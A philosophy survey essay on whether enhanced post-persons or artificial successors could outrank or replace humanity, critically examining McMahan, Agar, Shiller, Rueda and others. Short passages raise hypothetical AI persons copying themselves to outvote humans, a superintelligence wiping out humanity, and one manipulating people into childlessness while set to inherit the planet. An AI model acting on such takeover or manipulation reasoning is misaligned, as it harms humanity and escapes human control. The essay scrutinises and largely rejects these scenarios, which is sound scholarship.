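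If moral status depends on interests, as many utilitarians think, then beings with more or stronger interests might well deserve more weight than we do. Buchanan accepts this but prefers a view based on respect, partly because it explains why people have a higher status than rats. Such a view protects us, but that does not show that it is correct. Sparrow (2012), in *The Perils of Post-Persons*, finds little comfort in it because so many philosophers hold utilitarian views.

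### Degrees of inviolability

McMahan disputes the fourth step. He thinks hardly anyone really believes that persons are inviolable, because most people would allow the killing of one innocent person if nothing else could stop the murder of enough others. If "enough" is, say, a thousand, then inviolability comes in degrees, and a being could have more of it than we do.

He imagines "supra-persons" (most of the later literature says "post-persons"), whose minds surpass ours by more than ours surpass those of the cleverest animals. It might be permissible to kill one human to save 900 supra-persons, and it might take saving 1,100 or even 2,000 humans to justify killing one supra-person.

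These figures may not reflect a difference in status. McMahan also supposes that post-persons live much longer than we do and have a greater capacity for well-being, so each of them loses more by dying, which could explain the different numbers. A better comparison would be between a post-person and a human who each have one equally good year left. If killing the post-person were still worse, status might be the reason, but it is far from obvious that it would be worse.

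McMahan's other challenge concerns people who already exist. Some conscious humans have mental capacities and potential no greater than a chimpanzee's. Most people think it would be permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life, but nobody proposes killing one of these humans, even to save several others. Common-sense morality therefore puts all humans after birth above a threshold and all animals below it, and McMahan asks what justifies putting the threshold there.

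The capacity to reason can't fully explain why humans are above the threshold, because some of them lack it. Explaining it by species membership fits badly with the widespread belief that a human embryo has a lower status than an adult. If species did matter, biologists would have to determine whether post-persons were a different species, which might have a higher status than ours.

If these humans have the same status as we do, and we have the same status as post-persons, then status stays the same across a mental gap more than twice as wide as the one between us and chimpanzees. That makes it hard to explain why chimpanzees have a lower status than any of these groups. McMahan is suspicious of the idea that the only threshold lies just below us, which he calls "too congenial to be true", though he admits that his speculations prove nothing.

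He agrees with Buchanan that more of the same capacities probably wouldn't be enough for a higher status. But self-consciousness and the ability to act on reasons seem to have emerged as simpler animal capacities improved together, and further enhancement might produce something equally new. For example, post-persons might be able to experience other people's mental states directly while still reflecting on them from their own point of view. Or they might have the strong kind of free will that many people wrongly believe we have.

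If the kind of free will in McMahan's example is what gives persons a higher status than animals, and we don't have it, then we never had the higher status either. McMahan needs some other capacity to explain why we have a higher status than chimpanzees, and a reason to think that free will would create a further level.

### The reliable people of 2145

In a 2012 reply to Buchanan, David DeGrazia tried to describe post-persons. In his story, a genetically modified population in 2145 speaks ten or twelve languages and remembers its early childhood clearly. More importantly, its members are impartial whenever morality requires it and judge as well under stress as at leisure. They so rarely give in to temptation that they regard anyone who does as having a psychological disorder.

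DeGrazia argues that these people would have about as much reason to think they outrank us as we have to think we outrank animals. Buchanan could reply that we, unlike animals, are accountable. But a trained dog is slightly accountable, since we can expect it to come when called, and so is a small child who knows not to hit other children. If slight accountability isn't enough for full status, the people of 2145 could say that our haphazard accountability isn't enough either.

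Buchanan answered that DeGrazia's people would be more admirable than us without having a higher status, and that even the cleverest dogs are not accountable for reasons. His argument seems stronger. Even an unreliable person can ask why they should follow a rule, complain that it is unfair and apologise for breaking it, while an obedient dog can do none of these. Ordinary people are impartial some of the time, so DeGrazia's people are better at something we can already do. The same answer works against McMahan's example of direct experience of other minds, if that experience only makes someone a better moral agent.

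DeGrazia himself leans towards giving up levels of moral status. On this view, all beings that can feel have the same status, and we should treat them differently only because their interests differ. If four people and a dog are in an overloaded lifeboat, the dog should go overboard because it has the least to lose.

This may protect us less than Buchanan's threshold does, even though it sounds more egalitarian. Suppose the lifeboat holds four post-persons, each with a thousand good years ahead, and one ordinary human. By the same reasoning, the human should go overboard. Schwitzgebel notes that utilitarians favour humans over mice in this way while granting both equal standing in principle. Any being with much more to lose than us, such as a super-beneficiary, would have the same advantage.

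### Why Agar thinks post-persons are probable

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, worries about what radically enhanced people would be entitled to do to us, whereas in *Humanity's End* he had worried about what they would actually do.

Agar replies to Buchanan's second step that a threshold need not be the last one. A Spanish school might use a test to place students in introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal in ability and still belong in the same class, but a large enough improvement moves them up. If personhood is like the intermediate class, all existing persons are equal and much more capable beings could still have a higher status. Agar calls this kind of threshold weak, as opposed to a strong one, above which no improvement makes any difference to status.

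He then explains why nobody can say what qualifies someone for the higher class. If the requirement is a kind of reasoning, anyone who properly understood it could do it, at least haltingly, and would therefore already qualify. In *Why we can't really say what post-persons are*, he tells DeGrazia that descriptions of post-persons are bound to be unconvincing and that the fault lies with the audience.

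This would explain our ignorance if post-persons were possible. As Agar accepts, we would be just as ignorant if they were impossible, so he needs some positive evidence. He finds it in the levels of status that many philosophers already recognise:

- Rocks have no moral status, and may be sacrificed for anything that has some.
- Sheep and toads can feel, and count for something.
- Persons count for more.

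The capacity for practical reason has no known upper limit, unlike the capacity to speak English, which a person could perfect. Agar thinks it unlikely that there are three levels of moral status in the small range of this capacity we know about and no more in the vast range above it. He compares this to the argument that there is probably intelligent life elsewhere because the universe is so large, but thinks his is stronger because it starts from three examples rather than one.

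Three examples are still very few, and they aren't ranked by degrees of a single capacity. A sheep differs from a rock because it can feel, not because it has more practical reason. On Buchanan's view, persons also differ in kind from sheep, because persons can be accountable. If new levels of moral status require new kinds of capacity, then improving practical reason needn't lead to another level, however great the improvement.

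### Deferring to our superiors

Agar adds that cognitively superior beings would be better judges of moral status than we are. He believes that 0.999... equals 1, even though it seems absurd to him, because better mathematicians believe it. He draws on the philosopher Michael Smith's view that moral truths are what perfectly rational and informed people would agree on. Post-persons would be closer to that ideal, so if they sincerely judged that they had a higher status, we should believe them.

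David Wasserman objected that this shows more faith in moral expertise than even a believer in moral truth should have. Smith's evidence is the agreement that people slowly reached about matters such as slavery, women's rights and democracy. Before then, people with more education and power had often claimed to know that slaves and women ranked below them, and moral progress consisted largely of people ceasing to believe that claim.

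The comparison with mathematics has two further weaknesses. First, mathematicians gain nothing by persuading Agar that 0.999... equals 1, whereas post-persons would gain a right to sacrifice him. Second, a beginner can check the mathematics. If *x* is 0.999..., then 10*x* is 9.999..., so 9*x* is 9 and *x* is 1. But by Agar's own account, we could never check the argument for post-persons' higher status.

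In *Still afraid of needy post-persons* (2013), his reply to his critics, Agar restates his position using mice as an example. Mice that understood why persons outrank them would be persons themselves. Similarly, we can learn about post-persons only indirectly, by predicting the judgements that beings without our limitations would make.

No post-persons exist yet, so Agar has to predict their verdict from the three known levels of status. Deferring to them therefore adds no evidence to the argument from those levels, and someone who finds that argument weak has no reason to expect the verdict he predicts. If post-persons ever existed and claimed a higher status, Wasserman's question about their good faith would become important.

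### When post-persons could sacrifice us

Agar assumes that post-persons would treat us exactly as morality allows, and he thinks this might still be bad for us. In a supreme emergency, someone has to sacrifice a few to save a great many, such as a few nuclear plant workers to save a town. Post-persons might sacrifice us rather than one another, but such emergencies are rare. In a supreme opportunity, someone sacrifices others to gain a large benefit. At present nobody may do this to persons, so researchers may not perform lethal experiments on people even to cure a terrible disease, though they do perform them on monkeys.

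We might be protected because we are capable of practical reason. If so, we would keep our protection when post-persons arrived, since their arrival wouldn't make us worse at reasoning. Or we might be protected because we have the highest status of anyone involved. If so, we would lose our protection as soon as someone with a higher status could benefit at our expense. Agar prefers this second explanation. He observes that we feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on rhesus monkeys to help human patients, so beings of higher status seem to be allowed to benefit at the expense of lower ones.

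Post-persons might then have many uses for us. Because they would have developed from humans, we would make ideal subjects for research into their diseases. Agar also mentions the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that enhanced minds will eventually turn all available matter and energy into material for thinking, which could include our brains and bodies.

But the examples of carrots and monkeys don't support Agar's explanation over the other one. Carrots and monkeys rank below those who benefit, and they also lack practical reason, so both explanations allow us to use them. To decide between the explanations, we would need a case of beings who have practical reason but rank below someone else, and there are none.

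There is also some evidence against his explanation. Suppose vets test a vaccine on ten monkeys to protect a wild population of the same species. Only monkeys stand to benefit, so the ten have the highest status of anyone whose interests are at stake. If that made a being inviolable, this experiment would be forbidden, while the same experiment to benefit humans would be allowed. Most people who accept animal experiments would find that very odd.

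### Should anyone create them?

Agar concludes that we should not create post-persons. He describes them as especially needy, with needs that would take precedence over ours once they existed. Since we have no duty to create them, we can avoid those needs by not creating them. He compares this to climate change, where a moderate risk of very bad consequences is enough to justify precautions. If post-persons existed and permissibly sacrificed us, we could complain about whoever made them but not about the post-persons themselves.

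He doubts that post-persons would compensate us for harming us. Rhesus monkeys have suffered for research on Parkinson's disease, yet nobody would put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for a new treatment.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, finds a gap in this argument. Agar assumes that post-persons never mistreat us, but humans mistreat animals all the time. To learn anything from the case of monkeys, we would have to know how they would fare among humans who treated them only in justified ways. That depends on how much compensation humans would owe them, which Agar doesn't discuss.

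Douglas also argues that the harm to unenhanced humans could be outweighed. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add humans to a world that contains only the other animals. The animals would be worse off, but many of the humans would have fulfilling lives, and it isn't clear that the observer should refuse. Post-persons might have even better lives. If existing people could become post-persons and remain themselves, they would benefit too.

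Douglas's point about compensation is good, but his example of the godlike observer is less persuasive. The observer has nothing to lose and isn't answerable to the animals, whereas people who create post-persons would impose a risk on neighbours who can object. Douglas also relies on there being a reason to create good lives for their own sake. Narveson would deny this, which would leave only the benefits to existing people to weigh against the harm.

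Persson (2013), in *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?*, grants that a higher status is possible but disputes that the consequences would be so bad that we have a duty to prevent even a moderate risk of them. Sparrow thinks Agar is too optimistic. He argues that we should ask what post-persons would be likely to do to us, whether or not it was justified, and people's treatment of animals is not encouraging. If this is the worry, it makes little difference whether post-persons really have a higher status, because they might treat us badly if they merely believed that they did.

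### Is the threshold arbitrary?

A threshold seems arbitrary if it turns a tiny difference in ability into a huge difference in moral status. If the threshold were 40, someone who scored 41 would be inviolable, while someone who scored 39 could be used in experiments. Choosing 40 because all our friends score above it would not justify the threshold.

Buchanan's threshold is easier to defend because it depends on whether someone can take part in a practice. A brilliant lawyer's signature on a contract is no more binding than a baker's, provided both understand what they are signing. Similarly, if persons are owed respect because they can ask for a justification and give one, it makes sense that people who do this better are not owed more. Borderline cases, such as young children, are a reason to apply the threshold generously, but they don't show that it is arbitrary.

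This defence still leaves out infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities, so they need another basis for protection. Schwitzgebel suggests that they may have full status because they belong to humanity as a whole. One of his readers prefers the religious idea that God gave humans dignity by creating them in his image, and that it can't come in degrees because it was given. Either idea would protect the people Buchanan's threshold leaves out. But McMahan would ask why belonging to a group should matter so much, and people who don't believe in God will need another reason.

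Sparrow raises a different problem, which is that the standard of accountability could rise. What we count as reasoning depends on how we live. Creatures that lived for 100,000 years might regard us as gadflies, unable to hold a thought long enough to reason properly. If they communicated by linking their brains, they might hardly recognise our speech as making moral claims. They could then use Buchanan's own test to exclude us.

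The thirty thousand would find it hard to do this consistently, because they have told everyone else to make way and given reasons for it, which nobody does with a gadfly. If they blame us for refusing, they are treating us as beings who can understand a demand and answer for our response, and that is all Buchanan's threshold requires. This wouldn't stop post-persons who took what they wanted without arguing, but they would have given us no argument to answer.

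McMahan's suspicion that our threshold is self-serving applies equally to a second threshold just below the enhanced, which would suit them. Our threshold has the advantage of including the enhanced. It is more suspicious where it excludes chimpanzees, and McMahan's argument may be a better reason to treat animals well than to accept a lower status for ourselves.

### What a higher status would permit

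Even if all these replies fail and the thirty thousand do have a higher status, little might follow from it on McMahan's figures. If it is permissible to kill one human to save 900 post-persons, then killing 33 humans could be justified to save all thirty thousand from a murderer, but only if nothing else would stop him. At the same rate, killing eight billion humans could be justified only if 7.2 trillion post-persons were in mortal danger.

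Higher status of this kind gives someone a stronger claim in an emergency. A patient may have a stronger claim than you to the last ventilator, but this doesn't entitle him to your house. The thirty thousand are not in any danger. They want farmland, energy and minerals because they could put them to better use, so they are appealing to a supreme opportunity. To justify taking these resources, they would need Agar's further claim that we lose our protection once someone outranks us, and his evidence doesn't support that claim. Even people who accept animal experiments usually think it would be wrong to exterminate gorillas for their land.

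Political power may be a harder case. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* considers whether enhanced people might be entitled to set up institutions too complex for us to take part in, much as adults exclude children from voting. Buchanan had also discussed how a new framework of cooperation might give enhanced people extra civil and political rights, even if their moral status was no higher.

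The comparison with children also gives reasons against excluding ordinary humans. Adults must run things for children's benefit as well as their own, and most children will eventually get the vote, whereas ordinary humans in the enhanced people's society never would. Colonial governments also used to say that their subjects were like children, and they were poor judges of when those subjects were ready to govern themselves. If institutions don't have to be so complex, the enhanced could keep some that everyone can use, just as a specialist can explain a choice of treatments to a patient who couldn't perform any of them.

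### Equals who can multiply

Schwitzgebel describes three ways in which a being might have superhuman standing. Two of them are having far more of something that already matters, as McMahan and Agar suppose, and having some further property that we can't conceive of, just as a sea turtle can't conceive of cryptocurrency. He thinks the second is hard to rule out if moral standing has several sources, because we have no reason to believe that humans have all of them. But that possibility is a poor reason to give anything up, since anyone could claim to have a property that nobody else can conceive of.

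His third way doesn't depend on being superior. Future AI persons, if there are any, might be able to split into copies and merge again. There may be no correct answer to whether a being that can split into a hundred copies should count as one person or a hundred. For some purposes we might have to give it more weight than a human, even if we believe that all persons are equal.

In *New in Draft*, Schwitzgebel imagines a rich AI person who makes a million copies of itself just before an election. Each copy seems to deserve a vote, since denying it one would make it less than equal. A waiting period of several years would only delay the problem. If each AI person could copy itself once a year, thirty thousand of them could become 7.9 billion in eighteen years and 15.7 billion a year later. They could then outvote everyone else without anyone claiming a higher status.

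Buchanan's threshold does not protect against this, because it guarantees each person equal status but does not limit how many persons there are. Schwitzgebel considers designing AI persons with humanlike costs and delays on reproduction, so that they fit into existing institutions. He accepts that they might find this needlessly restrictive. It would be much easier to settle the matter before any of them existed, when the rule would not take away anyone's freedom to reproduce.

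## From 2017: The argument that humanity should replace itself

Even if no superior group would be justified in taking the planet from us, we might decide to give it away. The roboticist Hans Moravec came close to recommending this in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected intelligent machines to outgrow humans as children outgrow their parents, and seemed content for humans to fade away afterwards. The philosopher Eric Dietrich went further in *After the Humans Are Gone* (2007). He argued that evolution has left humans with lasting tendencies towards cruelty, that we could build machines with our better qualities but without these tendencies, and that we should then let ourselves die out.

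Dietrich's argument needs the machines to be morally better than us, but the people who build them would have the very faults he wants to leave behind. Shiller gave a more careful argument in 2017, based on well-being instead of virtue. These are its steps:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in any morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human vices and weaknesses.
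3. We should not improve our own lives at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice changes who those generations are.
4. If so, we should also greatly improve the lives of future generations when this costs us comparatively little, again even if our choice changes who they are.
5. The land, energy and effort that keep humans alive could support much better artificial lives.
6. So once we can create such lives, we should engineer our own extinction and leave them our resources.

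Shiller takes the first two steps for granted, with only brief support. Artificial networks already imitate some of what neurons do. He thinks that if they came to act just as we do, we would feel considerable pressure to conclude that they have experiences like ours. He blames human misery on evolution, which favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not our ancestors were happy. But companies may likewise select artificial minds for usefulness, whether or not those minds are happy.

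Almost everyone accepts the third step. It would be wrong to go on heating the planet for profit, even though the victims will owe their existence to our choice (the non-identity problem). Shiller then asks how it could be wrong to lower future well-being but acceptable not to raise it. In everyday life, a thief makes someone worse off, while a person who gives nothing to charity only fails to make someone better off. But if our choice determines who will exist, it doesn't make any particular future person better or worse off. We can only choose between a better-off group and a different, worse-off group. Shiller therefore thinks that a duty not to choose the worse-off group is also a duty to choose the better-off one.

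We could keep the two duties apart by holding that each generation must leave the next with lives at least as good as its own. On the scale used earlier, people living at 50 would do wrong by choosing a future at 20, but not by choosing a future at 50 over one at 90. Shiller rejects a related idea, that we must not change history's present course for the worse. Shiller's reason is that so much depends on our choice that there is no independent course to compare it with. Our own standard of living doesn't have this problem, since we can measure it without a forecast.

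Shiller also argues that nearly every major policy will do both good and harm in the distant future, so if only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything. That seems right, but it shows only that benefits can make up for harms, not that we have a duty to produce them. A hospital can decide that a drug's benefits outweigh its side effects without having a duty to offer every beneficial drug.

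The fourth step is still plausible when the sacrifice is very small. If taking a free vitamin before conception would raise the value of a child's whole life from 50 to 90, parents who didn't bother to take it would deserve some blame. So a lot depends on whether ending the human species could be a similarly small sacrifice.

### A comparatively low cost

Shiller rules out force and suicide. He suggests that artificial children could replace human ones, or that each human generation could be much smaller than the last. Suppose that every couple has one child, so that each generation is half the size of its parents' generation. If we treat today's eight billion people as a single generation, and allow 27 years for each new one, humanity shrinks like this:

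| Generations from now | Years from now | People in that generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 4 billion |
| 10 | 270 | 7.8 million |
| 18 | 486 | 31,000 |
| 26 | 702 | 119 |
| 33 | 891 | 1 |

The hardship might be modest for people now alive. South Korean women have averaged fewer than one child each since 2018 without being asked to. But the later generations (4 billion people, plus 2 billion, plus 1 billion and so on) add up to another eight billion, and most of the hardship would fall on them. There would be about two 57-year-olds for every 30-year-old, so machines would have to do much of the nursing. By the eighteenth generation, a city of ten million would have shrunk to about 38 people.

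Torres cites estimates that a species like ours needs between 150 and 40,000 members to keep enough genetic diversity. Depending on which estimate is right, people born after the eighteenth or the twenty-sixth generation might be unable to restore the species even if they wanted to, unless technology could help.

Shiller replies that the last humans need not despair, because they would have each other and their artificial offspring for company. That might be enough for some people, but others would find it hard to meet a partner because only 119 people would be left and most of them would be cousins.

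Shiller's principle refers to the burden "to ourselves", but people born five hundred years from now are among the future generations whose lives we should improve under that principle. Shiller also cannot dismiss their hardship on the grounds that they would never have been born under another policy, because he rejects that excuse in his third step. He would have to argue that the gain to the artificial generations outweighs their hardship.

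This shows that "comparatively" is ambiguous. If it means small relative to the benefit, almost any harm could qualify. Shiller notes that a permanent utopia would produce benefits for ever, which strengthens the reason to create it. But this would also make the harm of even a horrible transition small by comparison. If the harm must be small in itself, which is closer to his demand that humans die out in "relative comfort", the argument depends on whether those later people would be comfortable.

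Humanity would die out faster, in about 120 years, if everyone stopped having children tomorrow. Nobody would then be born into a dwindling species, but every young person who wants a child would have to give up having one, and for many that would be one of the largest sacrifices they could make.

### Shiller's replies to objections

One objection is that human imperfections give life its depth. Shiller agrees that a life without obstacles might be meaningless, but he doubts that we happen to have exactly the right amount of misery. Nobody teaches children to manage money badly so that they will appreciate solvency later. If some obstacles are good, we could design artificial creatures to face just those, even if they include gambling problems or a hopeless search for love. This answers the objection as far as total well-being is concerned, but it would be harder to justify to a creature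 that had been deliberately given a gambling problem.

Another objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller expects it to be easier to build a good life from scratch than to repair bodies and minds that didn't evolve to be easily repaired. Even perfected humans would need food, farmland and living space, which artificial creatures might not. But enhancement would shrink the benefit of replacement. If it raised the quality of human lives from 50 to 80, artificial lives at 90 would be better by 10 instead of 40, and Shiller's principle applies only to great improvements. Enhancement also benefits people who already exist, which replacement doesn't.

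The third objection Shiller considers is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. He replies that artificial creatures could differ from one another much more than humans do, and that we might keep a "token number" of humans in small communities. Finneron-Burns describes a similar case, in which a catastrophe leaves too few survivors to ever rebuild the population. Humans have not died out, but she suspects most of us would feel that humanity was over. She also compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if someone keeps replacing the trees, and asks how many trees make a forest. A token population may preserve the species in name without preserving what people valued about it.

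In a footnote, Shiller adds that it is about as plausible as his own thesis that we should also eradicate all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial creatures, because wild animals suffer so much. If he accepted this stronger thesis, he could no longer use one of his replies about diversity, that an efficient artificial population could return the rest of the planet to nature.

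He acknowledges several ways his argument might fail. It may be impossible to create artificial minds, or to know whether we have created them. Humans may be valuable in a way he hasn't considered. We may owe very little to future generations, though he calls this view extreme. He also accepts that readers may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. The assumption about cost seems the weakest, since even people who accept the others can doubt it.

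### The genetic version

Rueda makes a parallel argument for genetically enhanced successors, starting from procreative beneficence, Savulescu's principle about choosing the best child. Most people want humanity to have descendants of some kind. If humanity as a whole were choosing, it should therefore choose the best descendants it could have, and these might not be human. Rueda calls this the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, a duty to direct enhancement towards a posthuman existence "substantially more valuable than its predecessors".

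If posthumans had twice our average well-being, a population somewhat smaller than ours could still have more well-being in total. A strict utilitarian might then see human extinction as a final act of altruism, and as a duty. Preference utilitarians could object that posthumans don't exist and so have no preferences for us to satisfy. Rueda therefore bases the principle on an older form of utilitarianism that also counts the interests of possible people.

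Rueda then rejects the argument. He objects that the two species might come into conflict, that posthumans might never arrive, that we would neglect poverty and climate change while enhancing the entire world, and that laboratory animals would suffer. Supporters could reply that humans would share some of the benefits of enhancement, and that posthuman happiness might be great enough to make up for everyone's sacrifices. Rueda answers that it is unfair to impose definite harms on some people for the sake of benefits that others might never receive.

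Another difficulty is that posthumans might be dissatisfied with their own well-being and decide to make way for a still better species. If they accepted Rueda's principle, they would have a duty to do so whenever they could. No species would be entitled to stay and enjoy what its ancestors had given up so much to create. Shiller's argument has the same problem unless artificial lives can reach a level of well-being that nobody can improve on.

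The step from parents to humanity is also doubtful. Two parents can discuss and agree on a child, but eight billion people have no comparable way to decide. Rueda expects large parts of the population to refuse, and a partial replacement would not fulfil the principle, which calls for replacing human existence altogether.

### Successors as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, want artificial successors for a different reason. They think human extinction would be a great loss, and they would like something to survive us if climate change or an incurable virus makes it unavoidable. They suggest humanoid robots that learn to imitate particular people. The idea comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans to have a robot continue her daughter if the girl dies. The robots might not be conscious, but they could preserve human knowledge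 and perhaps restart organic life.

Under this insurance plan, nobody displaces anybody. A woman who names an heir in her will does not give the heir a right to move in while she is alive, and she need not think the heir deserves the house more than she does. Someone can therefore accept the plan and reject Shiller's thesis.

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, worries that this plan gives up on humanity too quickly, because the money might do more good spent on preventing extinction. The plan may also fail if the threat comes from AI. A superintelligence that wiped out humanity might seize the computers the successors needed, and if the successors were powerful enough to stop it, they could presumably have saved the humans as well. Erler accepts, though, that it would be irresponsible to have no fallback.

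Erler also doubts that unconscious successors would be worth much. Few of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of anything, even if the sleepwalker played the piano brilliantly. A planet of unconscious machines that kept getting better at chess and science seems empty for the same reason. He concludes that the case for conscious successors would be much stronger. But they would have interests of their own from the day someone switched them on. If people built them well before any disaster, humans and successors would have to share the planet, and people would soon face the choice that Shiller describes.

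Nobody could build billions of such robots, so someone would also have to decide whom to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether only young people should have successors, and whether to exclude criminals. They doubt that the world could settle such questions by majority vote, and propose that a machine-learning algorithm select the traits and the people, though voters could still decide whether to rely on it. But people would have to choose the algorithm's goals, and much of the disagreement would return there. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest training it on characteristics such as non-violence and concern for others, but admit that a society of kind and submissive robots might not flourish.

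Torres objects to the "digital eugenics" that Vilaça and Lavazza's paper explores. In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) replies that he and Lavazza never proposed to replace humanity, and that calling people eugenicists discredits them without answering their arguments. He is right about replacement, but eugenics also involves deciding which people and traits should continue. Vilaça and Lavazza ask whether criminals should have successors, so the comparison is to be expected.

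### Three views of extinction

The dispute was about a footnote in an article where Torres sorts views on human extinction into three groups. The groups differ on whether anything is bad about extinction apart from how it happens.

| View | Someone kills everyone | Everyone freely stops having children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Bad, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Even worse, because of what the future would have held | Bad, because the future is still lost |
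| Pro-extinctionist | Usually a terrible way to reach a better state | Better than continuing |

Torres, who mostly holds an equivalence view, thinks that a violent extinction would be worse than most of us can imagine. In ordinary disasters people can console each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world, but in an extinction they couldn't truthfully say this. Vilaça complains that Torres cites too little literature to justify treating these three views as the main positions, and that the article's scenarios about superintelligence are imaginary. He mentions that Google Scholar searches returned 259 and 174 results, but these counts don't show that any of the results contains a view the classification leaves out. The scenarios don't need to be likely, since they only have to show how the three views differ.

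The table assumes that nobody comes after us. If happier successors replaced us, people who hold further-loss views would disagree among themselves. Those who regret the loss of future well-being might welcome the successors, but those who regret the loss of human families and friendships would not. Shiller's thesis is pro-extinctionist if "humanity" means *Homo sapiens*. But Torres points out that Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include descendants with comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. On those definitions, replacing every member of *Homo sapiens* as Shiller proposes might not count as human extinction.

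This would matter in practice if anyone asked the public to approve a replacement. A voter who supported "the long-term survival of humanity" might not know that she had voted for a future without people, and her vote could count as consent only if the wording of the question made that clear.

### Who would have to agree?

Shiller avoids much of the problem of consent by letting people keep their right to have children, but a fairly small minority could then prevent the extinction he recommends. Suppose that 99% of people have no children, while the other 1% have three per couple. The refusers would number 80 million at first and grow by half in each generation. With enough land, they would reach eight billion in a little over 300 years. Voluntary extinction therefore requires nearly everyone to agree, and later generations to agree as well.

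The descendants may not choose to continue. Suppose that each generation in the halving plan has a 95% chance of deciding to continue, whatever its parents decided. The chance that all 33 generations continue is then only about 18%. The early generations could improve the odds by handing over the farmland immediately, but they would then be deciding for people who had no say.

A majority may set tax rates and speed limits, but that does not entitle it to end humanity. People who lose an ordinary vote usually have to comply, and they have reason to accept this partly because they may win next time. A vote to end humanity would eventually leave nobody to reverse it, and in the meantime the minority would have fewer children or none. Even a large majority also may not take certain things from people. Virginia's sterilisation law, under which Carrie Buck was sterilised, would have been no better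 if every other voter in the state had supported it.

A majority could still give up what belongs to its own members. If 90% of people wanted to leave their houses and savings to artificial heirs, the remaining 10% would have no obvious right to stop them. But the refusers would be entitled to more than survival. They would need enough land to live on, since the freedom to have children means little to people who can't feed them. They would also need schools, doctors and a government that listened to them. If the heirs could vote, they would soon heavily outnumber the refusers, who would need constitutional protections that the heirs couldn't vote away.

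Finneron-Burns defended a similar line between voluntary and involuntary extinction in 2017, using contractualism. On this theory, which comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She considered four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- Rational life and civilisation would be lost.
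- Existing people would suffer or die.
- The prospect of extinction would traumatise people.

She argued that contractualism can count only the last two. Someone who suffers can object to the principle that allows it, but people who are never born cannot, and neither can civilisation. So extinction need not be wrong if it does nothing to existing people against their will. The same reasoning protects people who refuse to be replaced. Contractualism compares individuals' objections one at a time, and a woman who faces compulsory sterilisation has a very strong one. The successors who would be happier than her children have none, however many there would be, because they don't exist.

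People who despair because everyone else has stopped having children suffer against their will, so a contractualist has to take their objection seriously. But a principle that spared them would require others to have children they didn't want, and those people would have a stronger objection. A contractualist can therefore condemn forced replacement while allowing humanity to end sadly, through millions of separate choices not to have children.

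In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019), Beard and Kaczmarek reply to Finneron-Burns that nothing in her contractualism prevents merely possible people from having a claim to exist. If they have such claims, contractualists could object to voluntary extinction. But possible successors may then have claims too, perhaps stronger ones, since they have better lives to gain. Defending humanity this way might therefore strengthen the case for replacing it.

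### When pressure undermines consent

A couple who read Shiller and decide not to have children have consented, even if the argument made them feel guilty. People often change their minds for moral reasons, and it would be strange to call a choice unfree because a good argument led to it. At the other extreme, China's one-child policy, from about 1980 to 2015, set many couples a limit much like the one in the halving plan. Officials enforced it with fines and, in many cases, forced abortions and sterilisations. Even then, Chinese women still had more than one child each on average.

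Most pressure would fall somewhere between these. A useful test is whether people can refuse without losing anything they would otherwise be entitled to. Parents can still refuse if their neighbours think them selfish, although it may be unpleasant, but they cannot refuse freely if they would lose their jobs or their child's place at school. A cash reward for childlessness is harder to judge, because a rich couple can ignore it, but it may work much like a threat for a couple who can't pay the rent.

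Pressure could also build without anyone intending it. As fewer children were born, schools and maternity wards would close, and a child might have no one of the same age to play with. By the tenth generation, having children would be much harder than it is today, even though the law had not changed. If that generation had none, it would be misleading to take this as support for their ancestors' plan.

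It also matters who does the persuading. If Torres's superintelligence talked everyone out of having children, we would have to tell good arguments from manipulation by something that reasons much better than we do. If the persuader also stood to inherit the planet, we would have the same reason for caution as a lawyer whose client rewrites a will with help from a nurse who would benefit from it.

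### Can consequentialists rule out force?

Someone who believes in rights can accept Shiller's thesis and still forbid anyone to impose it. Consequentialists may not be able to, since they judge actions by how good the results are. Simon Knutsson's *The World Destruction Argument* (2019) suggests that many can't. The argument in his title is an old objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that we should aim only to minimise suffering. That view seems to imply that someone who could painlessly destroy the world should do so, because the dead don't suffer. Critics often take this as a reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, which also counts happiness.

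Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism has a parallel problem. It implies that it would be right to kill everyone and replace them with beings whose total well-being would be slightly greater, even if the people killed were living in a paradise. According to Torres, Knutsson regards an empty world as the best possible one, though not a good one, so he may welcome the comparison, but his point doesn't depend on that view.

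A utilitarian can answer that nobody should try this in practice, because the killer might be wrong about the successors, or might kill everyone and then fail to create them. These are excellent reasons at present, but they would become weaker if conscious, happy successors already existed and had a long record of living well. Knutsson points out that negative utilitarians can give similar practical reasons against trying to destroy the world.

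Another answer is to count killing as bad in itself, in addition to the well-being the victims lose. Suppose each killing counts for 1,000, twenty times the well-being of an ordinary life at 50. The total loss from killing eight billion people is then at most 8.4 trillion. If eight billion successors live at 90 in each generation instead of eight billion humans at 50, they add 320 billion per generation. They would make up for the loss in 27 generations, or about 730 years. With a higher penalty it would take longer, but it would still happen unless the penalty were infinite.

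Some consequentialists judge rules instead of single acts. They could argue that a rule against killing people to make room for better ones has much better results than a rule that allows it, because ambitious groups would abuse any exception and everyone else would live in fear. This argument is more secure, since one favourable case would not overturn it. But it still depends on how people would behave under each rule, and a critic could propose an exception too narrow to abuse. Counting only gains and losses to existing people would be simpler but, as with the utility monster, would give no protection once the successors exist.

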